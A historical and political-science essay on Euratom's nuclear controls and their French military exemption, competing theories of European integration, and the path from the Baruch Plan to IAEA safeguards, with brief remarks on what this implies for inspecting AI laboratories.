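A Supply Agency under the Commission, Euratom's executive, had a right of option on ores and nuclear materials produced in the six countries. Producers had to offer their output to the Agency before they used, moved or stored it. The Agency also had the exclusive right to sign supply contracts, whether with sellers inside the Community or abroad. In a shortage, it would normally share out supplies in proportion to orders. Because only France and Belgium had known uranium deposits, Germany secured an escape clause that let users buy directly from abroad if the Agency could not deliver in reasonable time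 or could deliver only at an excessive price (Article 66).

The Commission recruited its own inspectors. Plant operators had to declare the basic technical features of their installations and keep records of the material they used or produced. Inspectors could enter relevant places at any time, examine data and question staff. If anyone tried to stop them, the Commission could ask the president of the Court of Justice for a warrant, and the president had three days to decide. In an emergency the Commission could order the inspection itself and seek approval afterwards (Article 81).

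The penalties for companies began with a warning. For a serious breach, the Commission could take away nuclear material or have the company placed under outside management for up to four months (Article 83). If a government ignored an order to end a breach, the Commission or another member state could take that government straight to the Court.

### The military exclusion

Euratom's inspectors had to check that material went to the uses its holders had declared (Article 77). Those uses did not have to be peaceful. The Supply Agency could refuse an order because of its purpose only if that purpose was unlawful or broke a condition set by a foreign supplier. France could therefore declare a military use for its own uranium without breaking the supply rules.

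Article 84 exempted material from the Community's controls if a state was specially preparing it for defence, or had afterwards placed it in a military establishment under an operational plan. The Community owned only material subject to its controls, so this material also stayed in national ownership. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) still contains the exemption.

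In 1956 Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, proposed a compromise: no member would test a bomb for five years, after which Euratom would vote on whether members could make nuclear weapons. French leaders replied that their parliament would never ratify a treaty that required France to give up its weapons plans. The Germans objected that exempting France would be unfair, because France could use military secrecy to avoid inspection while Euratom officials looked into German industrial technology. In January 1957 Adenauer gave way because he was determined to save the common market.

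The exclusion formally applied to every member, but in practice it was for France's benefit. West Germany had already promised not to make nuclear weapons, and France was the only one of the six preparing to build them. It tested its first bomb in February 1960.

### Civil inspection and national weapons

After rejecting a common army, France accepted common inspectors in its civil nuclear plants, but it would sign the Euratom treaty only if it kept national control of its weapons. This is good evidence that excluding weapons was necessary for French agreement, but weaker evidence that it was enough, because France was also getting help with an expensive industry and Euratom was part of a larger bargain over trade.

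Some states were willing to pool military power, as four parliaments ratified the European army. West Germany had no army to lose and would have gained equal status, while France had a large army and overseas commitments. Under the participation condition set out earlier, France was the leader and West Germany the follower. The coal and steel treaty also covered materials that armies needed, and it had no comparable exclusion. France agreed to share control of the industries behind its military strength but would not let others decide on its troops or its bomb.

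For AI, this suggests that leading states might accept inspection of commercial laboratories sooner than inspection of military systems, which the EU's AI Act also excludes. Such an agreement could still be useful, but it would restrict countries without a military programme the most. Euratom had a similar effect. Its plans for a common nuclear industry failed, and by the late 1960s it was stagnating, according to *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*. But its inspectors kept working, later in cooperation with the IAEA. Skogmar concludes that in the long run Euratom served mainly to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons.

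## Competing explanations of European integration

Since the 1950s, political scientists and historians have tried to explain why six Western European states pooled so much authority when governments elsewhere mostly kept to ordinary treaties. Some point to economic groups, some to the Soviet threat, and others to a few leaders with an unusual idea. The coal and steel community, the European army and Euratom are a good test of these explanations because the same six governments negotiated all three within seven years, with very different results.

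### Spillover from one sector to the next

The American political scientist Ernst Haas set out the first full theory of European integration, now called neofunctionalism, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). It starts with governments that have already pooled one sector for their own reasons. That sector is hard to run jointly while related sectors stay national. A common coal market works badly if each country sets its own freight rates, for example, so the firms that suffer ask for common transport rules too. Haas called this spread from one sector to the next spillover.

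Employers, unions and parties also notice that the common body can help or hurt them, and they organise across borders to lobby it. Its officials want a wider remit, so they draft new projects and look for allies. In time, some of these groups come to see the common body as the natural place to take their demands.

Niemann and Schmitter (2009) point out that scholars long disagreed about how far loyalties had to shift, and about whether spillover required a subject to stay out of politics or to become controversial. This makes Haas's theory hard to test. The loud French quarrel over the European army counts against the theory if spillover requires controversy, but falls outside it if spillover requires a subject to stay out of politics.

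Haas himself came to doubt the theory. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, began a boycott of the Community's meetings that paralysed its institutions for months, and neofunctionalism could not easily explain how a national leader could do this. In 1975 Haas called regional integration theory obsolete. European governments then created a single market and a single currency, and he withdrew that verdict in his introduction to the 2004 edition of *The Uniting of Europe*.

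Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, defends Haas against critics who treat his theory as a static claim that spillover is automatic. Rosamond reads it as a dynamic theory that can still help explain European and other regional politics. This reading is probably fairer to Haas, but a theory in which spillover can stall whenever a strong leader resists predicts less.

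### National interests and credible promises

The economic historian Alan Milward thought integration had rescued the nation-state. After the war, governments promised their citizens jobs, growth and decent farm incomes, and could keep some of these promises only with help from their neighbours. The French plan for modernising industry, which Monnet directed, needed coal from the Ruhr. Milward wrote that "the Schuman Plan was invented to safeguard the Monnet Plan" (quoted in Moravcsik, *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?*, 2013). Such governments gave up limited powers in the sectors where their own programmes would otherwise fail, and kept the rest.

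Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist at Princeton, turned the economic case into a general theory called liberal intergovernmentalism. It divides a negotiation into three stages:

1. Groups at home, mostly producers with something to gain or lose, shape what their government wants.
2. Governments bargain. Those with the best outside options need an agreement least, so they get most of what they want.
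3. Governments choose institutions that will make the others keep their side of the bargain.

At the third stage, pooling and delegation create a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others believe because breaking it has become damaging or difficult. If a government promises to cut its tariffs, its partners know that firms that lose from the cut will press it to cheat. They have more reason to trust the promise if a court can rule against the government without its permission.

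In *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*, Moravcsik (2018) says he tested each stage against a prominent rival explanation. At the first stage, the rival is the claim that governments pursue overarching national goals such as security or European unity. At the second, it is the neofunctionalist claim that earlier integration strengthens the common body's officials. Gillingham calls neofunctionalism an orthodoxy that was already tottering when Moravcsik attacked it.

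Security has some role in Moravcsik's theory. His book *The Choice for Europe* (1998) examines the part each leading government played in major negotiations from 1955 to 1991, which gives fifteen cases. By his own count, geopolitics and related ideology had an important effect in seven of them and fundamentally changed the outcome in three.

### Balancing the Soviet Union

In *Europe United*, Rosato (2010) rejects the economic explanations and argues that France and West Germany built the Community to balance against the Soviet Union and each other. Balancing here means building up enough power to resist a stronger state. Ordinary alliances are usually enough, but states facing an overwhelmingly strong adversary have to organise as efficiently as possible, which may mean accepting a central authority.

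International Security's *A Bleak Future for the European Project*, a summary for policymakers of Rosato's argument, states, "Nations consider real unification only when their very survival is at stake." In Rosato's account, Western Europeans feared that American troops would one day leave. Military strength depended on industry, so they started with a common economy and also considered a common army. Institutions created this way should last as long as the balance of power that produced them.

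This gives a clear prediction for the years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. *Europe's Troubles* (Rosato, 2011) concluded that the Europeans had lost their main reason to preserve the Community and that worse times lay ahead. Webber (2011) was also cautious, but on the grounds that Europe's unusual degree of integration depended on the commitment of Germany, its strongest economy, and that this commitment could fade. Britain has since left the EU, but several more countries have adopted the euro, so the record so far is against Rosato's forecast.

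### Leaders' ideas

Craig Parsons, another political scientist, accepts that France had to find some way of working with a recovering West Germany. Parsons (2002), in *Showing Ideas as Causes*, identifies three strategies that French politicians and officials favoured:

- Traditionalists wanted to keep what controls they could over Germany and otherwise rely on alliances and bilateral deals.
- Confederalists wanted broad but weak organisations, led by France and Britain.
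- Supporters of a "community" wanted supranational authority over France and Germany alike, even if Britain stayed out.

These views cut across party, ministry and economic interest. Parsons uses this to separate the influence of ideas from that of circumstances. If two diplomats from the same office and with similar backgrounds disagree about what France needs, their material position cannot explain the difference. If the same split runs through every major party, a leader has several possible majorities and may be able to choose among them according to personal conviction.

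An example with three groups of equal size shows how much leadership the community strategy needed to win. Confederalists and traditionalists each rank the other's strategy second and a community last. Supporters of a community rank the confederal strategy second. In a straight vote against either alternative, the confederal strategy wins by two groups to one. A community could win only if its supporters controlled the agenda and tied the vote to other questions.

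Parsons had argued in an earlier paper, *France and the social construction of Europe* (1997), that the Schuman Plan was a new interpretation of French interests. His theory explains less about why the resulting institutions survive, since de Gaulle kept the common market when he came to power in 1958 despite his traditional views. Parsons explains their survival with an idea borrowed from Haas's successors, that institutions are hard to undo once they exist.

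### Identity and the powers of the state

In 2009, Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks proposed postfunctionalism, a theory of what holds integration back. They argue that governments may see practical reasons to pool more authority, but once parties start to compete over the subject, voters judge it partly by what it means for their national identity. In their account, leaders could count on the public to go along with integration until about 1991. After that, referendums and Eurosceptic parties left leaders much less room to pursue it. For example, French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005.

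Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs explain why the EU has pooled markets much more readily than armies and taxes. They call the army, the police, taxation and public administration "core state powers". Governments can open a market largely by agreeing on rules, and most of them can expect to gain. Sharing soldiers or tax revenue means moving people and money, which makes the losers much more obvious. It also touches on what citizens think a state is for. The EU has therefore tended to regulate how members use these powers without acquiring many of its own.

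R. Daniel Kelemen and Kathleen McNamara, in *State-building and the European Union* (2022), compare the EU's development with the historical growth of states. Rulers who had to fight wars built armies, and tax systems to pay for them. The EU grew mainly by building a market, so it has strong courts, strong regulators and a currency, but little power to tax or use force. Like Rosato, they start from the idea that military threats centralise power, but in their account such threats did not build the Community.

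The table compares what the theories imply. Some entries are inferences from the mechanisms, because not all of these scholars made general predictions.

| Theory | Who joins | What they pool | How much authority they grant | When the process stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas | States with active interest groups and close economic ties | A technical or economic sector, then its neighbours | More as common officials gain experience and allies | When leaders resist; the early theory gave no clear limit |
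| Milward | States whose domestic programmes depend on their neighbours | The sectors those programmes need | As little as will protect the programme | When the programme no longer needs partners |
| Moravcsik | States whose producers expect to gain | Mostly trade and other economic policies | Enough to make promises credible | When important producers expect to lose |
| Rosato | States too weak to face a common adversary alone | Industry and trade, possibly armies | A central authority if the threat is overwhelming | When the threat fades or an ally takes on the burden |
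| Parsons | States whose leaders want a community, and partners who go along | Whatever problem is pressing at the time | As much as the leaders' ideas require | When those leaders lose control of the agenda |
| Hooghe and Marks | States whose voters tolerate it | Subjects voters pay little attention to | Less once parties campaign on it | When national identity decides an election or referendum |

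### Coal and steel

Spillover cannot explain the creation of the coal and steel community, because there was nothing yet to spill over from. Haas accepted that outside pressures led to this first step, and his theory concerns the integration that followed.

Milward's explanation fits France's need for Ruhr coal. But French steelmakers and the main employers' association opposed the Schuman Plan, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which producers' interests determine government preferences. Milward can reply that Monnet's planners had a wider view of the economy than the steel firms did. Moravcsik's own study begins in 1955, so it does not have to explain the Schuman Plan.

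Rosato's explanation drew four critiques, which were published together with his reply (Krotz, Maher and colleagues 2012). Ulrich Krotz and Richard Maher pointed out that the Schuman Declaration refers to preventing war between France and Germany. David McCourt and Andrew Glencross asked why Britain stayed out if the purpose was to balance the Soviet Union. Rosato answered that even without Britain, the six had roughly as much economic power as the Soviet Union, so Britain, safe behind the Channel, could leave the balancing to them. He also put the Soviet advantage in combined military and economic power at about two to one. His argument therefore holds only if the six were weak enough to need a common authority but strong enough to do without Britain.

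Rosato's main argument against the German explanation is that France could have contained Germany without giving up sovereignty, such as through international control of the Ruhr. He thinks fear of Germany shaped the terms, by making France insist on an equal say, but did not cause the decision to integrate. Yet France already had such control in 1950 and was about to lose it.

Norrin Ripsman, another contributor to Krotz and colleagues, suggests a less direct explanation that fits this better. The Soviet threat led Washington to rebuild German industry, which frightened France. On this account, the Soviet Union was a cause of the Schuman Plan even though France worried mainly about Germany.

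Parsons estimates that only about a third of Schuman's coalition welcomed the plan, including perhaps 50 of the 166 deputies in his party. Georges Bidault, the prime minister and a member of the same party, preferred a looser arrangement with Britain. Two other ministers held secret talks with the British about moving the project to the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), where governments would have kept their vetoes.

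Schuman went ahead anyway. By the time parliament voted, he had negotiated away the Ruhr controls, so he could argue that the alternative was no supervision of Germany. He also won votes with concessions on colonial policy. A defender of Milward or Rosato could object that Schuman, as foreign minister, felt pressures that ordinary deputies did not, but Bidault was under much the same pressures and drew a different conclusion. That makes this episode one of Parsons's best pieces of evidence.

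### The European army

France proposed a common European army in October 1950, before anyone had signed the coal and steel treaty. The Korean War and American demands for German soldiers explain the timing much better than spillover does. By August 1954, the High Authority had been at work for two years, yet the French parliament still rejected the army. Neofunctionalists can reply that Haas expected integration to advance through economic and technical subjects, where interest groups had most to gain.

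Economic explanations also do poorly. One version holds that French leaders wanted to share the cost of rearmament to protect social spending, and that support fell when a more conservative coalition took over in 1952. Parsons replies that the earlier coalition had never agreed on the army either. Deputies also did not follow the industries they usually spoke for. The aircraft maker Marcel Dassault, a Gaullist deputy, opposed the treaty even though it would have guaranteed contracts for French aviation. Some conservatives with close ties to steel and textiles supported the treaty while those industries campaigned against it.

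The proposed European army should be the easiest case for Rosato to explain, since it was the most direct way to balance Soviet power. He argues that it failed because France was reluctant to give up its military sovereignty and had an alternative in NATO, which kept the Americans in Europe. If the Americans left, he adds, the Western European Union could quickly become an integrated force. Moravcsik finds this argument original but objects that Rosato cites no memo or statement by a national leader showing that anyone reasoned this way.

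Mark Sheetz and Jean-Yves Haine, who also contributed to Krotz and colleagues, think France cared more about its strength relative to Germany. They add that a successful European army might have encouraged the Americans to go home. President Eisenhower thought US troops could leave within four to eight years, which would have left France to face both the Soviet Union and a rearmed Germany without them. Rosato objects that industrial strength is the basis of military strength, so if France had worried that much about relative power, it should have refused the coal and steel community too. This is a fair objection to a theory based only on relative power, but it is weaker if governments find it harder to share soldiers than steel, as Genschel and Jachtenfuchs argue.

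The vote supports Parsons. Conservative Independents voted 66 to 28 for the treaty, Socialists 53 to 50 against it, and the Radicals and their centrist allies 44 to 41 against it. Parsons argues that supporters were always a minority in most parties and that the plan advanced only while Schuman controlled foreign policy. Schuman's coalition collapsed in March 1952 over religious schools and social policy. Many observers believed that parliament would have ratified the treaty if the negotiators had finished slightly sooner.

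If those observers were right, the refusal owed a lot to bad timing, and the army's failure is weaker evidence that states never pool their forces. But the treaty, if accepted, would still have had to survive de Gaulle, who led the opposition to it and became president less than seven years later.

Postfunctionalism explains the language of the debate better than it explains the pressure on deputies. Opponents talked about the nation and its army, but the public was paying little attention. In a poll of May 1953, 60% of French respondents did not know whether France had ratified the treaty. In July 1954, 36% supported it, 31% opposed it and 33% had no opinion. Members of parliament stopped the European army over national identity, decades before Hooghe and Marks think ordinary voters became the main obstacle to integration.

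### Euratom and its exemption

Of the three cases, Euratom seems to fit Haas's theory best. Monnet left the High Authority in 1955, and his Action Committee campaigned for a new community in a related field. But Parsons finds no major French actor who changed position in response to supranational lobbying between the coal and steel treaty and the 1957 treaties. French nuclear experts, who knew most about the subject, mainly wanted to work with Britain or through bilateral deals, and the head of the secret weapons programme called Euratom "dangerous nonsense".

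The economic theories explain the bargain better. Sharing the civil costs helped France to keep its weapons programme national, which is close to what Milward would expect. The link with the common market fits Moravcsik's theory, since each side gave way on the treaty that mattered more to the other. Moravcsik dismisses the nuclear provisions as symbolic and Euratom as a failure. That is reasonable if the aim was a European nuclear industry, but he undervalues the inspections.

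Rosato leaves Euratom out of *Europe United*, an omission Moravcsik finds hard to justify in a book about security. If fear of the Soviet Union drove the six founding states together, a shared nuclear deterrent would have been an obvious project. France wanted its own bomb instead. Sheetz and Haine quote Mendès France as saying that the bomb would be the main difference between France and Germany. Fear of Germany therefore explains both Euratom's inspections and the French exemption better than fear of the Soviet Union does.

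Parsons can explain how the talks began, because Antoine Pinay, the foreign minister in 1955, went beyond instructions that ruled out even discussing a common market. But a leader's ideas cannot easily explain the exemption for weapons, because French governments insisted on it whether or not they were enthusiastic about Europe. The idea of core state powers fits the exemption well, because Euratom's authority did not extend to the armed forces.

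### Disputes over the evidence

The most serious charge against *Europe United* is that it misrepresents its sources. Moravcsik checked several dozen citations that looked suspicious and were central to the book's argument, and found that nearly half seriously misrepresented the original. Because he selected them this way, the proportion can't be generalized to all the book's citations.

Rosato cites a German government document as evidence that business opposed a customs union. According to Moravcsik, the document reports that the main employers' association favoured one. He also dates it to 1952, three years before Adenauer took an interest in the common market, while Rosato dates it to 1955 or 1956. If Moravcsik is right about the date, Adenauer may have followed business's lead.

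Campbell (2014), in *Europe's Twentieth-Century Wars*, goes further and calls Rosato's use of the literature fundamentally dishonest. Campbell agrees that the Soviet threat eventually brought Western Europe together, but objects that Rosato treats it as already dominant in May 1945, when the wartime allies were still cooperating. Rosato defended his evidence in a 2013 reply to Moravcsik and Parsons. Even if every correction is right, the balance-of-power theory could still be partly right, but *Europe United* would be poor evidence for it.

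Moravcsik has faced similar criticism. In a 1999 symposium on his book *The Choice for Europe*, a reviewer questioned the claim that it relied unusually heavily on "hard" primary sources. Moravcsik had conducted over a hundred interviews, and the reviewer thought this was much what other serious researchers did. In 2004 Robert Lieshout, Mathieu Segers and Anna van der Vleuten checked his sources on de Gaulle in detail in "Soft Sources, Weak Evidence". Moravcsik says some of the criticisms concern clerical errors. He promised to publish the source material for every citation in a twenty-page section on de Gaulle so that readers could check it.

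### Separating security from economics

Historians can sometimes separate security motives from economic ones when the two called for different policies. West Germany in 1955 is the clearest example. According to Moravcsik, Adenauer's first choice on security grounds was another single-sector community with strong central institutions, covering a field such as nuclear energy or transport. Business leaders wanted a broad market, and when they threatened to withdraw their support, Adenauer changed course within hours. But if trade had been the only concern, Germany would probably have preferred a free trade area that included Britain. Economic pressure explains why the common market covered so many goods, and security helps explain why Germany accepted one limited to the six.

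France's motives in 1950 are much harder to separate, because control of the Ruhr served both economic and balance-of-power aims, and Monnet appealed to both in his memorandum of 3 May. Public statements are even less useful for telling them apart. Rosato quotes Pinay's wish to save "Europe's economy and its freedom" as evidence for the balance of power, and Moravcsik replies that it supports an economic explanation just as well.

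Circumstantial evidence will not settle the matter, since almost every French leader had both motives. Moravcsik recommends looking at intentions, domestic coalitions, the timing of changes and the consistency of policy. For the Schuman Plan, the most useful documents would be:

- private comparisons of the plan with alternatives that served only one motive, such as a guaranteed supply of Ruhr coal without a common authority, or military guarantees without a common market;
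- dated drafts that show whether officials changed their minds after news about steel markets or after news about German rearmament;
- letters and minutes that show whether companies approached ministers first or ministers approached companies;
- negotiating instructions that rank the points on which France would give way.

Adenauer's concession on Euratom shows that he cared more about the common market, but not whether he wanted it for trade or to hold the Western alliance together. The best evidence would be a private discussion in which ministers had to give up one of these benefits to keep the other.

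### What the theories share and where they conflict

France could not manage West Germany's recovery alone, so some form of European cooperation was very likely. All of these theories are compatible with that starting point. Parsons, who gives the most weight to ideas, agrees that postwar conditions ruled out isolation and war.

The explanations conflict over whether those conditions also required a strong common authority. If economic need or the balance of power determined French policy, France would have ended up with something like the Schuman Plan even with Bidault in charge. If Parsons is right, Bidault would have chosen a weaker organisation that included Britain, and France's partners would probably have accepted it.

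## Nuclear inspection, from refusal in 1946 to acceptance

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic industry to an international authority if other countries accepted the same control. The Soviet Union refused. Today almost every country without nuclear weapons lets international inspectors check its nuclear material. The inspectors have far less power than the American plan would have given them, and they do not check the arsenals of nuclear-armed countries.

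### An authority that owns the plants

The American plan began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of technical advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The planners first tried to design an inspection system. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as excerpted by Atomic Archive, concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while atomic energy stayed in national hands. The early steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are the same, so inspectors would have to guess what a government meant to do with its plants. Governments would also compete in these activities, and inspectors alone could not police that competition.

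The report, published in March 1946, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous activities: the supply of uranium and thorium, the plants that made bomb material, and research on explosives. Countries would keep other research and the safer kinds of power reactor, under licence. International ownership would make inspection easier, because if only the authority may run an enrichment plant, any national plant an inspector finds is a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

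President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Congress was nervous about giving away secrets. According to a 1972 congressional study on govinfo, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once Baruch had assured the committee that nothing would be disclosed without safeguards.

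Baruch's main addition to the plan was punishment for violations. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, so any of them could have blocked action against its own violations. Baruch told the Commission on 14 June 1946 that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

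The plan would take effect in stages. The authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control, so its staff would need early access to Soviet territory. The United States would release more information as the treaty came into force and the authority began work. The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only once an adequate control system was operating and the punishments were in place. Baruch left the timetable to the authority's charter.

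### Why each side refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing stocks within three months. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violators. Meanwhile, a committee would study methods of control and sanctions, and the veto would stay. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home that evening that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had spoken in support of Baruch.

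The United States would not destroy its bombs in return for a promise alone. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history, it was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and saw the Soviet troops in Europe as a threat that the bomb helped to deter. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have lost its advantage within months, before anyone had agreed how to check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs.

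The Soviet Union objected that the American plan preserved the American monopoly, because the Soviets would have had to open their territory and give up the right to build a bomb while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet government also expected other members to outvote it. When the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals at the end of December, ten members voted in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without a veto, the Soviet government would have faced a similar majority whenever the authority accused it of cheating.

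The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that the Soviet position moved a little that autumn. A scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose the very idea of verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet veto would still apply. American negotiators still insisted on much more than inspection. A New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that the Americans had first called inspection the most effective method of control, then lost interest when the Soviet Union offered it. But inspection alone did not meet the objection in the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

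A fairer order of steps might have made the American offer harder to refuse in public, but it probably would not have produced an agreement. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the offer, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up and understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

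### When inspection reveals too much

A government that does not plan to cheat on an arms agreement can still have good reasons to refuse inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that might arm in secret and another that wants to check on it. Inspection has to be thorough enough that the inspected state would not gain by cheating. But it may also reveal where that state keeps its weapons, how good they are and how to attack them. If inspection reveals too much, the other state gains more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement.

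More inspection is needed when a state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by doing so. States will accept less inspection when the relevant sites also hold other secrets. An agreement based on inspection is possible only if the level needed is no higher than the level states will accept.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a state that cheats. Suppose successful cheating is worth 60 to that state and getting caught costs it 40. It will keep the agreement only if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

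40*p* ≥ 60(1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 0.6

For the inspecting state, the agreement is worth 50. An attack is worth 20 if it has learned nothing from inspection, and 20 + 60*p* if it has. It will keep the agreement only if

20 + 60*p* ≤ 50, so *p* ≤ 0.5

Inspectors need at least a 60% chance of catching a cheat, but any chance above 50% exposes the inspected state to attack, so no level of inspection satisfies both states. The table shows two changes that would make an agreement possible.

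| Situation | Minimum *p* to deter cheating | Maximum *p* that is safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60% | 50% | No agreement |
| Inspectors learn less about other secrets, so an attack is worth 20 + 40*p* | 60% | 75% | Agreement possible |
| Cheating is worth 40 and getting caught costs 60 | 40% | 50% | Agreement possible |

A state also does not need to admit inspectors if satellites and spies already have a 60% chance of catching it cheating. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, and spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories, partly because civilian planes were easy to convert to military use. Britain refused such inspections because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, which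 the head of its navy ministry called "the bareness of the cupboard".

The trade-off can also change during a negotiation. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had narrower inspections. For one missile factory, American negotiators devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

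Soviet leaders accepted inspection partly because they stopped believing their generals and decided that the military opposed it mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This is a problem for the theory, because the leaders changed their opinion of the secrets while the secrets stayed the same. If observers can tell how severe the trade-off was only from what leaders said during the talks, they can't easily use it to predict whether talks will succeed. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role, arguing in a 2026 book that leadership changes and social unrest can create opportunities for arms control.

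### Inspection in exchange for technology

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much more modest international agency, which would spread civil nuclear technology and check that recipients did not use it for weapons. The agency began work in 1957 as the IAEA. It did not own the world's nuclear plants, and at first it inspected only projects that it had helped or that governments had placed under its safeguards, usually because a supplier required them to. A country could avoid inspection by building plants without help from the agency or from a supplier that required safeguards.

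The agency also cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's board can report a violation to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. The veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies there. On the board, 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22. The leading nuclear countries therefore accepted a body in which their place was secure and that could not act against them if they or a friendly permanent member objected.

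The Soviet Union was at first hostile to the agency's safeguards but began to support them in 1963. By then both superpowers had large arsenals and worried about other states acquiring nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders were particularly afraid of a West German bomb. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty, but they left the article on inspection blank because they had not agreed on it.

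The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It divides its members by whether they had tested a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, although France and China did not join until 1992. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline and does not require them to accept inspections.

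For many countries this was a good exchange, because they had no realistic prospect of a bomb and wanted help with reactors. It explains less about why countries such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea joined, since they could probably have built one. American allies had a security guarantee that reduced their need for nuclear weapons, and they risked losing it if they built them. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and soon afterwards, under heavy American pressure, gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered countries without an ally only a weak assurance. They said in June 1968 that they would ask the Security Council to help any non-nuclear member that faced nuclear aggression.

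*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) treats the system as collusion between the superpowers. This account fits their identical treaty drafts and their pressure on allies better than the view that states simply traded restraint for reactors. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, which India rejected as discriminatory, and all three built nuclear weapons.

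### Fears of industrial espionage

West Germany, Italy and Japan had growing nuclear industries and hoped to export reactors and fuel. They feared that foreign inspectors would steal their designs, especially as the IAEA employed people from communist countries and from commercial rivals. Companies in the nuclear powers would not have to admit inspectors. Euratom already inspected civil plants in its six member countries, which also did not want IAEA inspectors to replace or duplicate its work.

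In December 1967, the United States and Britain volunteered, as a concession, to open their civil plants to the IAEA. This had little value as a check on weapons, because both countries had separate military plants. But it answered part of the commercial complaint and made the treaty look less unequal.

The more important concession limited what inspectors would look at. In 1970 and 1971 a committee of the IAEA's board worked out a standard safeguards agreement for NPT members. Its main idea, which engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre in West Germany had helped to develop, was to follow the nuclear material and look at the rest of the plant as little as possible. Each government reports how much material it has and where. Inspectors compare these reports with the operators' records, then weigh and sample material at agreed "strategic points". Seals and cameras show whether anyone has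 moved material between visits.

The aim is to detect in good time if a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb, is missing. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agreement also requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and lets a government object to particular inspectors.

Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed their agreement with the IAEA in 1973. Euratom kept its own inspectors, while the IAEA gained the right to check their findings and take its own measurements. West Germany and Italy ratified the NPT in May 1975. Japan wanted treatment no worse than Euratom's and ratified in June 1976. Japan's agreement with the IAEA similarly let the agency use Japan's national inspections.

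These dates suggest that the espionage fears were more than a bargaining tactic, since all three governments had signed the NPT by early 1970 but waited for an acceptable form of inspection before ratifying it. Some German and Japanese politicians also hesitated because they did not want to renounce nuclear weapons permanently. The safeguards agreement could not remove that objection, but it did remove the commercial argument against ratification.

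### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The same compromise made cheating easier. Inspectors were good at checking declared material but seldom looked for undeclared material or plants. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere but almost never had.

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They saw only the declared buildings. Other buildings on the site housed part of a secret weapons programme, which also included an enrichment plant at Tarmiya. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered the programme within months. Coe and Vaynman point out that Iraq had also hidden the programme's extent from American intelligence.

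The IAEA responded first with measures it believed it could take under existing agreements, such as collecting dust samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. Wider access needed fresh consent. In May 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each government can choose to sign. It makes three main changes:

- Governments declare much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of parts for enrichment equipment.
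- Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting.
- They can take environmental samples to look for undeclared work.

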